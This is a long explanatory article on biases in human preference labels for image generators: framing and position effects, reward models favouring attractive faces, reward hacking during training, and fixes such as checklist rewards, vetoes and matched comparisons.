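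The method doesn't measure the preferences of the remaining 20%, who follow the side. The share of the whole population that prefers A could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if all of them prefer B, to 70%, if all of them prefer A. It is 62.5% only if their preferences are split the same way as everyone else's.

People who care little about the choice have less reason to resist the pull of the side, so those who follow it may well have different preferences from those who don't. If A's supporters strongly prefer A while most of B's only slightly prefer B, more of B's supporters will choose by side, and 62.5% will overestimate A's support in the population. Goldin and Reck found such a difference in data on workplace pensions, where employees were either enrolled automatically or had to sign up. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled.

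Goldin and Reck suggest changing how strongly the frame affects people. Suppose the figures of 70% and 50% came from rushed judges, and a random group with more time picks A 66% of the time when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. Then 56% always pick A and 34% always pick B, so the consistent group has grown from 80% to 90% of judges. Six of those ten extra percentage points are for A and four are for B, so 60% of the people who became consistent prefer A. Researchers could use this as a clue about what the 10% who still follow the side prefer.

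This works only if extra time changes how consistently people choose and not what they prefer. That is doubtful for images, because someone who looks longer may notice a malformed paw and change their mind.

These estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that nobody is drawn to the right. Without it, some people who seem to prefer A consistently might just be picking the right-hand image. The same two percentages would then be compatible with anywhere from 20% to 100% of the population preferring A, so most people could prefer B even though B never wins more than half the votes on either side. Among the consistent judges, A's 62.5% share would become a minimum, because people drawn to the right would count equally toward A and B, hiding part of A's lead.

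Finally, the method removes only the bias that comes from the parts of the context the researchers varied. If the question favours polished images in both layouts, people will consistently pick the polished image, and the calculation will count this as their preference. To detect that bias, the researchers would need to vary the question too.

### Labels without a preference behind them

All these methods assume that the judge has a preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used to train AI models don't reflect one. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer:

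| Kind of answer | Example with hedgehog images | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | The images look the same to the judge, who has to pick one | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | The judge thinks of a shirt one day and a phone the next | Ask a better question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement failure | The judge misreads the task | Fix the task or screen the judges |
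| Genuine preference | The judge reliably prefers watercolours | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from ratings of text. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had given identical content ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how common such ratings are. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

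The researchers also looked at PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. In a small additional survey, which wasn't designed as a controlled experiment, about 13% of people rated equivalent content inconsistently.

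Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, which suggests that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out or that a better statistical model can absorb. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may partly come from the scale, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, whatever they think about the differences between requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

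They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the same should hold for a clean image beside a badly distorted one. Their argument applies more naturally to close pairs, especially where the software doesn't allow ties, as in HPDv3. Repeating the question can reveal judges who have no preference between two such images, but not that one judge takes "better" to mean prettier and another closer to the prompt, because both may answer the same way every time. To detect such differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing judges about how they understood the question, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

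## What do biased labels do to reward models and image generators?

If people's choices are consistently biased, a reward model trained on them can learn the bias, and a generator trained to raise the model's scores can exaggerate it. Two studies from October 2026 cover parts of this process. One follows people's preference for attractive faces from their choices to a generator's images. The other trains leading generators on votes from the Arena leaderboard and examines what goes wrong.

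### Attractive faces get better rankings

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated every face, but two of the four in each set were photographs of celebrities. One instruction was to rank the images by "image fidelity/quality", and another was to rank them by "aesthetic preference". Each person then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

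The main test uses only the two photographs in each set. None of the photographs was labeled "blurry" in the original dataset, so they should differ little in quality. People still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when ranking by fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The gap in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photographs was larger when people ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effects.

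Attractiveness is a property of the image, so only the difference in choices between the two wordings is an effect of context. Someone asked for an aesthetic preference may reasonably choose the more attractive face. Someone asked about fidelity doesn't have that reason, so their choice looks more like a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities the halo effect.

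The wording result is experimental, because the researchers decided which instruction each person saw. The link between attractiveness and rank is only a correlation. People rated the faces after ranking them, so they may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just put it first. The more attractive photographs might also have had better lighting.

### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used these choices to simulate a contest between real and AI-generated faces. From each set they took one real face and a more attractive AI-generated one. They ran the comparisons in 10,000 random orders, updating the Elo scores after each comparison. They also ran a contest in which the real face was more attractive.

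| Contest | Attractiveness, real | Attractiveness, AI | Elo, real | Elo, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real face less attractive | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1,438 | 1,562 |
| Real face more attractive | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

In the first contest, the AI faces lead the real photographs by about 124 points, which means they win roughly two comparisons in three. The lead is 117 points among people who ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic preference. If the real photographs are the better images, as the researchers assume, this leaderboard is in the wrong order.

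But the judges evidently saw little difference in quality. A straight line between the two results puts the real and AI faces only about 20 points apart at equal attractiveness. This rough calculation suggests that attractiveness decided comparisons between images of similar quality, but it doesn't show that an attractive face would make up for obvious flaws.

The researchers also selected the pairs to create a large gap in attractiveness. On a real leaderboard, many prompts don't ask for a face, and competing generators may differ less in how attractive their faces are. Mannering and colleagues present the 124 points as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as an estimate of the error in existing ones.

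### Do reward models learn the same preference?

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and edited one labelled attribute at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" or "attractive". They edited each photograph for 40 attributes, at four random strengths per attribute, which produced 16,000 images. They then scored the images with five reward models trained on human preferences, all with the caption "a photo of a face", and calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

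| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Place among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

The edits caused these changes in score, but an edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it younger or smooth its skin. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee only attractiveness changed. Using real photographs avoids this problem but provides only correlations. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two photograph collections, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. When the researchers predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 attributes and gradually forced out the weaker ones, "attractive" remained longest by a wide margin.

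There is some evidence that the pattern comes from training on preferences. The researchers also scored the edited images with CLIP, the image-text matching model underlying several of these reward models. "Attractive" was not among the five attributes most strongly related to CLIP's scores. But this doesn't prove that the judges' halo effect is responsible. If the better generators in a dataset also made more attractive faces, a reward model could learn to favour attractiveness from judges who cared only about visible flaws.

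The evidence for a connection to question wording is weaker still. Mannering and colleagues note that ImageReward has the lowest correlation and that its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste, which they call a "plausible explanation". But ImageReward also differs from the others in its underlying model, its images and its annotators, who had to rate images for specific qualities before ranking them. Its guide also asked annotators which images they would prefer to receive. To test the explanation, someone would have to collect labels for the same images under both wordings and train the same reward model on each set.

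More detailed captions reduced the correlation in four of the models but did not remove it. For ImageReward, the correlation disappeared when the captions were AI-written descriptions of each image. Some of the preference for attractive faces therefore seems to arise when the text gives the reward model little other information for scoring the image.

### What happens when a generator raises the score

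Mannering and colleagues next trained two image generators to raise their reward scores, one using HPSv2.1 and the other using PickScore. As training went on, the generated faces were rated more attractive by a separate program that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1. The faces also became younger and more often female.

Another experiment used ReNO, which adjusts the generator's starting noise step by step to raise the reward, without changing the generator's weights. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and the reward was HPSv2.1. After 20 steps, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2.1 score also rose for both generators, even though the images fitted the prompt worse.

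This is causal evidence about the reward model, because the researchers compared images from the same generator before and after raising the reward model's score. It doesn't show where the reward model's preference came from. Adjusting the noise to raise any score might change a face, so a control is useful.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO, with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital" that don't specify race. They started with noise that produced a person of a particular apparent race, then checked whether a classifier assigned the person to a different group after optimization. They included a control, a score for fine detail in the image that involves no training data.

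| Score being raised | Trained on human comparisons? | Non-White faces classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Yes | 89% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| CLIP | No | 36% |
| PickScore | Yes | 21% |
| Fine detail | No | 20% |

These figures are averages over the Asian, Black and Latino starting groups. HPS is built on CLIP, so the jump from 36% to 89% suggests that preference training added much of the shift. But PickScore is also built on CLIP and trained on human choices, and it produced hardly more of a shift than the control, so preference training doesn't always produce this distortion.

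PickScore had a different problem. Raising its score led a classifier to mark a larger share of images as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points when the prompts named a woman and 7 points when they named a man. Part of the contrast between PickScore and HPS might come from who labeled the data, since Pick-a-Pic used anonymous users of a web app and HPDv2 used contractors with written rules. The datasets' prompts and images also differ.

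*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined people's choices between an image of a man and an image of a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18, a split that could easily be due to chance. When Cai and colleagues compared a video generator before and after other researchers had trained it on a version of HPS, the share of men rose only slightly, from about 74% to 76%. They also report that reward models trained on rebalanced choices can steer a video generator towards a different mix of people. This is more direct evidence that the labels matter, because the researchers changed the labels on purpose.

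Distortion can also come from a reward model's underlying network, not only from its labels. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models that learned from the same preference data but had different underlying networks. Generators trained on either one eventually produced stiff, front-facing people and piled-up details, but their images also changed in different ways depending on the reward model. Relabelling the data would not necessarily have removed those differences.

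### Subtracting the bonus for beauty

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores after training. They wanted a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their corrected score is

corrected score = original score + β₀ × predicted attractiveness + β₁

The two β values are chosen so that the new scores stay close to the old ones but depend as little as possible on attractiveness. If a reward model gives attractive faces a bonus, β₀ comes out negative and removes part of it. The researchers measure the remaining dependence with mutual information, which is zero when knowing a face's attractiveness tells you nothing about its score.

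They generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, set the β values on 1,000 and tested on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 scoring Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. For FLUX.2 faces, it fell from 0.09 to about zero. Across the four reward models they corrected, the largest remaining correlation was 0.11.

The method takes few resources, but it depends on another program's attractiveness ratings, which come from particular annotators and have biases of their own. It also removes from the score any real quality that correlates with attractiveness, such as a well-drawn face. The test covered only the scores, not whether a generator trained on the corrected score would follow a prompt for an unattractive face.

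### The reward rises while the images get worse

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without producing images that people would prefer. A bias too small to matter when someone uses the score to pick the best of a few images can become serious in training, because the generator can keep exaggerating whatever the reward model overrates. For example, suppose a prompt asks for a hedgehog with two hats, and the reward model overrates glossy fur. If making the fur glossier is easier to learn than drawing the second hat, the total score can rise while the hat is still missing.

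Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with HPS as the reward. The colours in its images became unnaturally strong, and it scored lower on drawing the right objects. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, most measures of quality began to collapse. Adding a reward from an object detector helped only partly, and the images still looked over-saturated.

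Some of this damage has little to do with people's taste. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible fault, such as a duplicated limb, and the other had none. HPS scored the faultless image higher in only 108 pairs (53%), and ImageReward did so in 68%. Generators trained on an object detector, which involves no preference labels, also produced distorted objects. A reward model can fail to detect faults, and training a generator on it then does not discourage them.

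*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports a similar problem with much newer generators and far more data. The Arena team trained FLUX.2 using only its own reward model, then using only PickScore. Both times, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The team measured quality by having Google's Gemini compare images from the trained and original models on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

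Even at its best checkpoint, the version trained on Arena votes won only 50.7% of these comparisons, and the PickScore version won 46.1%. Both followed the prompt less well than the original FLUX.2, and the gap grew with training. The Arena version remained competitive on appearance. The team attributes the weaker prompt following to the use of a single score, which lets gains in appearance compensate for missing content.

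### Checklists, gates and vetoes

To repair this, the Arena team kept the preference reward and combined it with others that check specific things.

The first addition is a checklist of yes-or-no questions. An AI model writes the questions for each prompt, about 18 on average, and a second model answers them for every generated image. If the prompt is for a colouring-book page with tiny skulls, one question asks whether there are skulls and another whether they are tiny. If the image has no skulls, the question about their size automatically counts as a no. The reward is the share of questions answered yes.

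A checklist of requested things can encourage clutter, because adding objects makes a yes more likely. When asked for toys made only of steam, a generator trained with the checklist also drew a solid wooden horse. The team therefore added questions about unrequested content, but applied them only to prompts that an AI model had classed as strict. A strict prompt, such as one for a logo with no background, calls for nothing extra, whereas flowers may be welcome beside a country road in an Impressionist style. Two of the researchers checked 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the AI model's classification 89.5% of the time.

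The gate makes the penalty for decoration depend on the prompt. The preference reward model already receives the prompt, but evidently doesn't use it enough.

Even with the checklists and the gate, the team still found garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographs in 205 failures from the best version of FLUX.2 so far. Given a prompt for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept to that style, but the trained one made something close to a photograph. The team saw the same drift with prompts that were explicitly for cartoons.

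In response, they added two vetoes. For prompts that require a non-photographic style, an AI judge decides whether the new image or one from the original generator looks more photographic. The other check looks for garbled text in every image. If either check finds a problem, the image loses any positive preference reward, but a negative one is unchanged.

Here is an invented example for the strict prompt "a flat cartoon hedgehog, no background". The rewards are rescaled so that 0 is the batch average, then added up.

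| | Preference | Checklist | Nothing extra | Sum without veto | Sum with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic hedgehog | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cartoon hedgehog | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The veto takes away the photograph's 2.0, so training favours the cartoon instead. Passing the check adds nothing to an image's reward, so the generator can't raise its reward just by learning to pass the check. Treating the check as an ordinary extra reward gave a win rate of 52.6% over the original FLUX.2, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

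### How well did the repair work?

Finally, the Arena team averaged the weight changes from two training runs, one with vetoes and one without. The table gives Gemini's win rates for each version's best checkpoint against the original FLUX.2.

| Training reward | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
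| The same, plus a ban on extras for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with the ban only for strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Strict-prompt ban and vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Most of the improvement came from combining preferences with the checklist. Limiting the ban to strict prompts also helped, by 3.7 points with the Arena reward and 6.1 with PickScore. The vetoes led to more wins for clean text and following the prompt, but didn't raise the overall win rate. This change in which comparisons the generator won may be why averaging the two versions worked so well.

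Human voters compared the models on the Arena leaderboard. FLUX.2 rose 69 points, from 1,133 to 1,202, so the new version should beat the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4, trained without vetoes but with an extra reward for correct text, gained 19.5 points, only slightly more than the margin of error. Its new score of 1,223.5 put it ahead of every open-source model on the leaderboard as of 4 September 2026.

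The team put only the repaired versions on the leaderboard, so the evidence that training on preferences alone fails comes from AI judges. For FLUX.2 with PickScore, a second judge, GPT-5.4, put the preference-only version slightly ahead of the original, at 51.7%. For Ideogram 4, both judges put the preference-only version far behind with either reward model. The leaderboard's voters come from the same site as the votes that trained the reward model, so if they favour attractive faces, a generator that makes more such faces would gain points there as well.

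### Bright or dim, busy or plain

Two reward models can favour opposite kinds of picture. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt they made 16 versions, scored them with a reward model, and trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest. They observed that training on HPSv2's scores led to bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while training on PickScore's led to dimmer, plainer images with muted colours.

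Whether this did any harm depended on the generator. BrushNet already made vibrant images, and training it on HPSv2 made them garish. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer images, and the same reward improved them. As the amount of HPSv2 training data increased, other reward models' scores kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell. The researchers suspect that the reward models share some biases. If so, checking one reward model with another can miss reward hacking.

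Shen and colleagues also ranked the 16 versions with nine reward models and averaged the ranks. This gave more balanced images, probably because opposite biases partly cancelled out. Averaging should help much less when most of the models share a bias, as they seem to for attractive faces.

### When the user wants an ugly picture

A user may want an image that most judges would reject. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that reward models built on one general standard of beauty override such requests. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had an AI model add features that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They generated one image from the original caption and another from the altered one, then used each reward model to pick the image that better suited the altered caption.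 A large AI model, which the researchers checked against human ratings, supplied the correct answers.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP (matches images to text; no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (the same) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP could match these images to their captions, so the task wasn't too difficult. HPSv3 more often chose the conventionally attractive image that ignored the request. The two weakest models belong to the family whose annotators were told either to put appeal ahead of the prompt or not to judge only by how well the image matched it. PickScore learned from people who had written their own prompts. We would expect this pattern if the judging rules affected the results, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

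Guo and colleagues found the same tendency with emotions. They edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the right face in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. A version of FLUX trained partly on HPSv2.1 also drew angry faces poorly. Its score for matching the requested emotion was 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while the version it started from scored about 0.5 for both.

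HPSv3 also gave human art low scores. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, and wrote captions that asked for those effects. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 scored clean AI-generated images of the same subjects an average of 5.9 points higher than the photographs. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, lower than the output of most modern generators.

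Most people want attractive pictures, and Guo and colleagues accept that a generator can reasonably make them by default. But they argue that this general preference shouldn't override an explicit request. They point out that Google's Nano Banana can make both polished and deliberately unattractive images, so developers don't have to choose between the two. Their argument is strongest when the prompt clearly asks for the unusual quality, because the user's wish is then part of the reward model's input.

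They also object to HPSv3's agreement filter, because unusual tastes are most likely to show up in the pairs it discards.

### Why developers still use preference rewards

Despite these problems, preference rewards usually improve images on average. In the Arena experiments, training on the checklist alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, because the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Adding the preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%. People's votes evidently reflect aspects of image quality that the checklist's 18 yes-or-no questions don't cover.

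Training the reward model on more votes also raised the win rate. The Arena team trained reward models on different numbers of votes and used each in the same recipe, with the checklist and the gate. The win rates were 53.7% with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of more than five million. A bias could persist despite these gains, because a reward model can become more accurate about most pairs while still favouring the wrong image in some.

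Even training on HPS alone raised the overall score of Hong and colleagues' generator from 0.278 to 0.359 on a test of whether images are consistent with the prompt, realistic and attractive. Adding a reward for avoiding visible faults, which needed only about 200 example images, raised it to 0.380. Realism improved from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so some of what HPS rewarded as beauty apparently came at the expense of realism.

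Human judges agree that the training can help. In a blind comparison by Shen and colleagues, 30 volunteers preferred the version of FLUX.1 Fill trained on the averaged rankings in 45% of pairs and called another 40% ties. But an average like this is a poor measure of how a generator handles unusual requests. A generator that improves 95 ordinary pictures and ruins five meant to look sad or ugly would still win the comparison easily.

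## How does ranking within one frame isolate the preference?

Developers can avoid some of this distortion before training starts by carefully choosing which images people compare. gwern complained about Midjourney's ranking page that choosing an abstract painting over a swimsuit photograph reveals little about the user's reasons, and guessed that better-chosen pairs could improve a user's profile more in 50 comparisons than the page was doing in over 1,500.

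Some arithmetic supports the direction of this guess, though not its size. Suppose a user slightly prefers watercolours to photographs, by 0.3 on the logistic scale. If both images show the same hedgehog, the watercolour wins σ(0.3) = 57% of the time. If the subjects differ, the user's preference for one might add 2 to that image's score. The watercolour then wins 91% of the time when it has the favoured subject, and 15% when the photograph does.

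In the Bradley–Terry model, one choice provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between two scores, where p is the chance that the first image wins. This peaks at 0.25 for an even split and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. The matched pair provides 0.24. The mismatched pairs provide 0.08 and 0.13, or about 0.11 on average if the two cases are equally common. Putting the difference of 0.3 two standard errors above zero therefore takes about 180 choices between matched images, or about 420 between mismatched ones.

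Even the figure of 420 assumes that we already know how much the user likes each subject. If we ignore the subjects, watercolours win 53% of the time, which looks like a style difference of only 0.13, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 990 choices. Matching the subjects reduces the number of choices needed here by a factor of between two and six, whereas gwern guessed a factor of 30. But gwern also wanted the page to stop repeating images and to show pairs with unpredictable outcomes, which could reduce the number further.

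Mismatched subjects can also reverse the measured preference, and extra clicks wouldn't correct this. If the photograph has the favoured subject in 70% of pairs, the user picks the watercolour only 38% of the time, despite preferring watercolours.

How much people like a photograph's subject can even affect how they judge its technical quality. Gao, Tao and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, give the example of two photographs with no technical flaws. People may still give a higher quality score to the one they find more pleasing.

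Midjourney wants to know which subjects a user likes as well as which styles, so pairs with different subjects still have some use. It later announced in *Profiles and Moodboards* that setting up personalisation had become up to five times faster. It didn't say whether it had changed how it pairs images, so the improvement isn't evidence for matching. Users can now also keep several profiles, so they can rate images for T-shirts in one and for wallpapers in another.

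### What cancels and what remains

We can write the value that people see in image x, when they judge it in frame f, as a sum of three parts:

value(x, f) = r(x) + g(f) + h(x, f)

- r(x) is the image's average value across all the frames of interest.
- g(f) is the frame constant, which raises or lowers every image in the frame by the same amount.
- h(x, f) is the interaction, meaning whatever this image gains or loses in this frame beyond what the other images do.

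To make the split unique, we require g to average zero across frames, and h to average zero across frames for each image and across images in each frame. Here is an invented example in which people like hedgehogs more on T-shirts than on phones, and the bold cartoon suits shirts especially well:

| Image and purpose | r | g | h | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon, T-shirt | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
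| Watercolour, T-shirt | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cartoon, wallpaper | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Watercolour, wallpaper | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

When people compare images A and B in the same frame, the frame constant cancels:

value(A, f) − value(B, f) = r(A) − r(B) + h(A, f) − h(B, f)

On T-shirts, the cartoon leads by 1.1 and wins 75% of the time, but as a wallpaper it trails by 0.5 and wins only 38%. These results would be the same whether everyone loved or hated hedgehog T-shirts.

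When two images are rated in different frames, the difference between their scores also contains g(f) − g(f′), which can outweigh the other terms. If one group rated the watercolour for T-shirts and another rated the cartoon for phones, the watercolour would score 1.7 higher, even though the cartoon is better on shirts and on average. On Midjourney's page, the frames differ in their prompts, and a user's dislike of swimsuits acts as a frame constant that lowers the score of every swimsuit picture.

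The interaction h doesn't cancel, so the T-shirt comparison shows the total lead of 1.1 but not that 0.3 of it comes from r and 0.8 from h. To separate them, researchers also need the wallpaper comparison, where the lead is −0.5. The average of the two leads is 0.3, which is the part from r. But for someone who sells T-shirts, 1.1 is the right answer because it describes what people want on a T-shirt.

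But h can also contain framing effects. Suppose the T-shirt question stresses polish, which adds 1.5 to the more polished watercolour. The watercolour now leads by 0.4 and wins 60% of the time. Every comparison in the frame uses the same question and includes the same bias toward polish, so a ranking of the images will look consistent despite the framing effect.

If the wallpaper study also uses the biased wording, even comparing the two frames won't reveal the bias. The bonus for polish is then the same in both frames, so by definition it becomes part of r, the average value. Researchers can detect the bonus only by changing the question.

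### Setting up matched comparisons

A team that wants to know whether people prefer flat colours or soft shading on a T-shirt could proceed like this:

1. Fix the prompt, purpose, question and layout, and put the purpose in the question: "Which hedgehog would look better on a T-shirt?"
2. Make images that differ in shading and are otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Randomise where each image appears, record its position, and allow ties.
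4. Ask each judge to rank a small group of images, perhaps four.
5. Turn each ranking into pairs, and keep a record of which pairs came from the same ranking.

Without a stated purpose, the team would have a mixture of frames, even though every screen looks the same.

Several methods produce images that differ in only one respect. Two versions of a generator often produce similar layouts if they start from the same random noise. *FocusDPO* (2025) damaged one area of an image and used the undamaged version as the winner.

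Some evaluations already follow most of these steps. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), judges saw a prompt, an image that matched it, and a more stereotypical image that didn't. They had to consider only how well each image matched the prompt, and they could declare a tie. The side on which each image appeared was random.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compared a video generator with a trained version of it, using matched starting noise. Sixteen people judged the same 600 pairs, three for each of 200 prompts, on faithfulness to the prompt. They chose the trained version in 29% of judgements and the original in 17%, a lead of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). They called the rest ties.

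That interval is wide for 9,600 judgements because the researchers allowed for repeated prompts and judges. If the judgements had been independent, the interval would have run from about 10.7 to 13.3. By this calculation, the 9,600 judgements carried only about as much information as 350 independent ones.

Pairs taken from the same ranking depend on each other in another way. A ranking of four images yields six pairs, and a judge who misreads one image may get three of them wrong. Six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these form a ranking, so a ranking cannot record circular preferences. Researchers should therefore count each ranking as one unit when they calculate uncertainty. They should also keep all its pairs together when they split the data into training and test sets, or the test will partly measure whether the reward model was trained on the same judgement.

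An alternative is to show every pair separately. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) formed all 36 pairs of the nine generators' videos for each prompt. Judges can then contradict themselves, and there is no third option on screen that might act as a decoy. But the number of pairs grows quickly with group size, which is another reason to keep groups small.

### When the images are too alike

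If two images are nearly identical in every respect, people have little to base their choice on. Each click still provides almost the maximum information about the size of the difference, but it takes a great many clicks to establish which image is better:

| Difference in value | Better image wins | Choices needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 57% | about 180 |
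| 1.0 | 73% | about 20 |
| 2.0 | 88% | about 10 |

The images should differ clearly in the attribute under study and match in everything else. Comparing flat colour with heavy shading will give a usable answer much sooner than comparing two barely different amounts of shading.

*Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected images for the same prompt overlap heavily in how well they match the prompt, whereas ideally they would form distinct groups. This is compatible with gwern's advice to keep images as similar as possible "except on esthetics", because in both cases the images should differ in the quality that the system is supposed to learn.

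Gao and colleagues suggest letting judges skip hard pairs and training only on the easy ones. They studied photographs damaged by compression, blur and noise, and note that people struggle to compare two photographs with similar amounts of damage, especially when the photographs show different things. Skipping hard pairs works well for damage because people mostly agree on what a badly damaged photograph looks like. In matters of taste, dropping the hard pairs hides how close the two images are, as HPDv3's agreement filter does. Recording a tie keeps that information and gives judges an alternative to guessing.

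A clear difference in one attribute can also exaggerate how much people care about it, because people pay most attention to whatever differs most between two items, as Bower and Balzano argued about electoral districts. When two images of a hedgehog differ only in that one is missing the hat, people have only the hat to judge. Perhaps 95% of them choose the image with the hat, but the missing hat might matter much less to them if the images also differed in colour and composition. A matched pair is therefore good evidence of which version people prefer, but weaker evidence of how much of something else they would give up for it.

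To measure that trade-off, a team has to vary both the number of hats and the polish of the fur. It could make four hedgehog images, combining one or two hats with plain or polished fur, and compare all six pairs. The most useful pair sets a plain hedgehog with two hats against a polished one with one hat. The ImageReward and HPDv2 guides gave annotators opposite instructions for resolving this conflict.

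### One question at a time

Another way to narrow a comparison is to ask about one quality instead of overall preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 918,315 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt, and overall quality. For each criterion, the researchers turned each annotator's two ratings into a win, a loss or a tie, then averaged the three results.

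They used these labels to train MPS, one of the reward models that Mannering and colleagues later tested on faces. Besides the image and the prompt, MPS receives a list of words representing the question. For aesthetics the list includes "light", "color" and "tone", and for detail it includes "face", "hair" and "hands". The model compares the prompt with this list and ignores prompt words that have little to do with the list. If a prompt mentions pink light and a position, the light therefore counts when the question is about aesthetics, and the position counts when the question is about how well the image matches the prompt.

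The table shows how often each model picked the image that annotators had favoured:

| Reward model | Overall | Aesthetics | Match to prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| PickScore's design, trained on the new data | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| A separate MPS for each question | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| One MPS for all questions | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

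By design, PickScore gives an image the same score whatever the question is. Even after training on the new data, it did little better than chance on detail, so the image with the better details evidently often wasn't the one people preferred overall, which a single overall label doesn't show. Overall preference is also the hardest of the four for MPS to predict, perhaps because annotators weigh the separate qualities differently or have different uses in mind.

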